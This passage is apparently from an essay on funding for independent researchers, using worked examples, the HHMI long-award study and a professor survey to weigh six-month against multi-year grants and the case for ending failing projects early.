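Some invented numbers show how strong the pressure can be. Suppose a bold project has a 30% chance of producing something worth 10 units, but only at the end of two years. A modest project reliably produces half a unit every six months. The expected value of each depends on the grant:

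| Funding | Bold project | Modest project |
|---|---|---|
| One two-year grant | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Six-month grants, 80% chance of each renewal | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Six-month grants, 80% chance with results, 60% without | 0.6 | 1.5 |

With a two-year grant, she and her funder both prefer the bold project. With six-month grants, she has to win three renewals, which removes the bold project's advantage even if reviewers ignore the lack of results. If they count the lack of results against her at all, the modest project is clearly better. If she chooses it, she may win every renewal and publish twice a year. Her funder would not notice that anything had gone wrong, and a later follow-up would not reveal it.

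Real researchers sometimes escape this pressure. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi proposed three projects to NIH, whose reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of the grant on it anyway, had strong evidence within four years, won the renewal and later shared a Nobel prize for the work. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V*, an essay sceptical of the case for long funding, argues that a modern Max Planck could have won grants for his chemistry and worked on the side on black-body radiation, the problem that made him famous. Both approaches require enough slack to work on something other than what the reviewers expect. Capecchi had about four years before anyone checked his progress, while the researcher in the example has three months.

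### Five-year awards and breakthroughs

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) examined whether long awards lead to bolder research. It looked at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity that appoints biomedical scientists for about five years at a time and usually renews them at least once. HHMI funds people and leaves them free to change projects. Its first review is lenient, and anyone it drops gets two more years of funding. NIH funds a specified project and is much less forgiving of failure at renewal.

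The economists compared 73 scientists HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes who still had to seek ordinary grants. HHMI picks outstanding people, so a simple comparison would mistake their talent for an effect of the award. To reduce this bias, the economists dropped anyone without a reasonable match, which left 69 appointees and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to the prize winners whose past papers, NIH funding, field and career stage were most like those of HHMI appointees. Finally, they compared the change in each person's output from before the appointment to after it, so that any lasting difference in ability would cancel out.

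The HHMI scientists published an estimated 39% more papers, and 97% more papers in the top 1% by citations, than they otherwise would have. They also moved further from their earlier topics. They published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, which the economists emphasized because merely picking future stars should not have produced more failures. But the scientists' total output rose by a similar proportion, so the share of their papers that failed may hardly have changed.

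The two groups' output was similar for about three years after the appointments, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder that checked on them every six months would have seen no benefit from its patience for several years.

The method cannot rule out that HHMI's judges picked people who were about to do something bold. HHMI's longer terms also came with more money, more freedom and better feedback, so it is not known how much of the effect came from length alone. HHMI scientists did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants.

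Everyone in both groups of the HHMI comparison had a university post, and their awards lasted five years in one group and three to five in the other. An independent researcher with a good record might gain even more from moving from six-month to three-year grants, because six months leaves no time for a slow project. The HHMI results offer very little guidance about newcomers, who have no record to match on.

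### What researchers would give up for more time

Professors don't seem to value longer grants very highly. In the survey that linked risk-taking to tenure, Myers and Tham also asked 4,175 American professors how large a long hypothetical grant would have to be to be as attractive as a short one. On average, the professors would give up about $57,000, roughly 7% of the grant, for each extra year in which to spend it. They valued a 1% increase in money more than three times as much as a 1% increase in time.

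These professors were mostly choosing how to fund projects, because their universities paid most of their salaries. Grants covered only about $25,000 of an average salary of $157,000. For an independent researcher, stretching a $50,000 stipend from six months to twelve would halve her monthly income, so she might well refuse it even if she wanted a longer award at the same monthly rate. Funders could learn more by asking their grantees how much monthly pay they would give up for a two-year grant instead of four six-month grants that they had to win one at a time.

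Myers and Tham expected people to care more about time if they needed little equipment, disliked risk and found it hard to raise money elsewhere. They ranked the professors in their survey on these and similar traits. The fifth expected to care most about time would give up about $71,000 for another year, compared with $44,000 for the fifth expected to care least. Many solo researchers, especially theorists, are more like the first group, so they may also value time more.

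Tenured and untenured professors both said that a longer grant would make speed less of a priority, which suggests that some of the hurry in science comes from having to win the next grant. But realistic changes, making a grant 15 to 30% larger or longer, shifted the share of people choosing any given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. Myers told *Nature* that a professor on a one- or two-year contract has to perform soon whatever the length of the grant. Independent researchers have no contract apart from the grant, so a longer grant removes that deadline for them.

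Only 3.3% of the professors emailed completed the survey, although they closely resembled the rest in funding and publications. Their answers also had no consequences for them. Myers and Tham conclude that grant design probably affects who applies more than how the winners work. That fits S.E. Montgomery's remark that parents and people with mortgages may never apply for a six-month grant.

### When stopping early is right

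Short grants can also end projects that should end. Azoulay and colleagues drew on a theory by Manso, one of the three coauthors, in which a funder gets more daring work if it can promise not to withdraw support after a bad start. Keeping that promise means continuing to fund some projects that the funder would do better to stop.

Suppose ten researchers begin two-year projects, three of which will succeed. After six months, four of the other seven are clearly going to fail. Ending those four frees 72 months of pay, enough for three more two-year projects. If new projects also succeed 30% of the time, the funder should get about 3.9 successes on the same budget instead of three. But if reviewers also end one of the good projects by mistake, the total falls to about 3.1. With two such mistakes it falls to about 2.4, fewer than if the funder had supported all ten projects for the full two years.

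The calculation therefore depends on whether a reviewer can distinguish slow work from hopeless work at six months. In experimental work on language models, an idea can fail visibly within weeks, so a deadline probably saves time. In theoretical work, where a year without a result is normal, reviewers are much more likely to make mistakes. The calculation also assumes that someone with two years of funding would stay with a hopeless project to the end. HHMI's scientists could switch projects, and a grant for a person's general research would allow the same.

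Paying for several years at once also reduces how many people a funder can support at first. In Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026), an analyst named Berg explains that NIH has begun to make fewer grants, each with more money over more years, so fewer scientists get funding even if the budget looks intact. At one point in early 2026 it had made about 2,300 new grants, roughly half as many as a year before, though slow payments may account for part of the drop. Similarly, a small fund with $1 million a year could support ten researchers on one-year grants of $100,000. If it switched to three-year grants paid in full at the start, it could support only three people in the first year, about seven in the second, and ten again in the third.

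HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remainder at the second, but it funded the people it dropped for two more years, which gave them time to look for other support. A proportional extension of a twelve-month grant would last almost five months. A researcher whose funder offered this could apply elsewhere on the day of the rejection, wait 90 days for an answer and still have more than a month's pay left.
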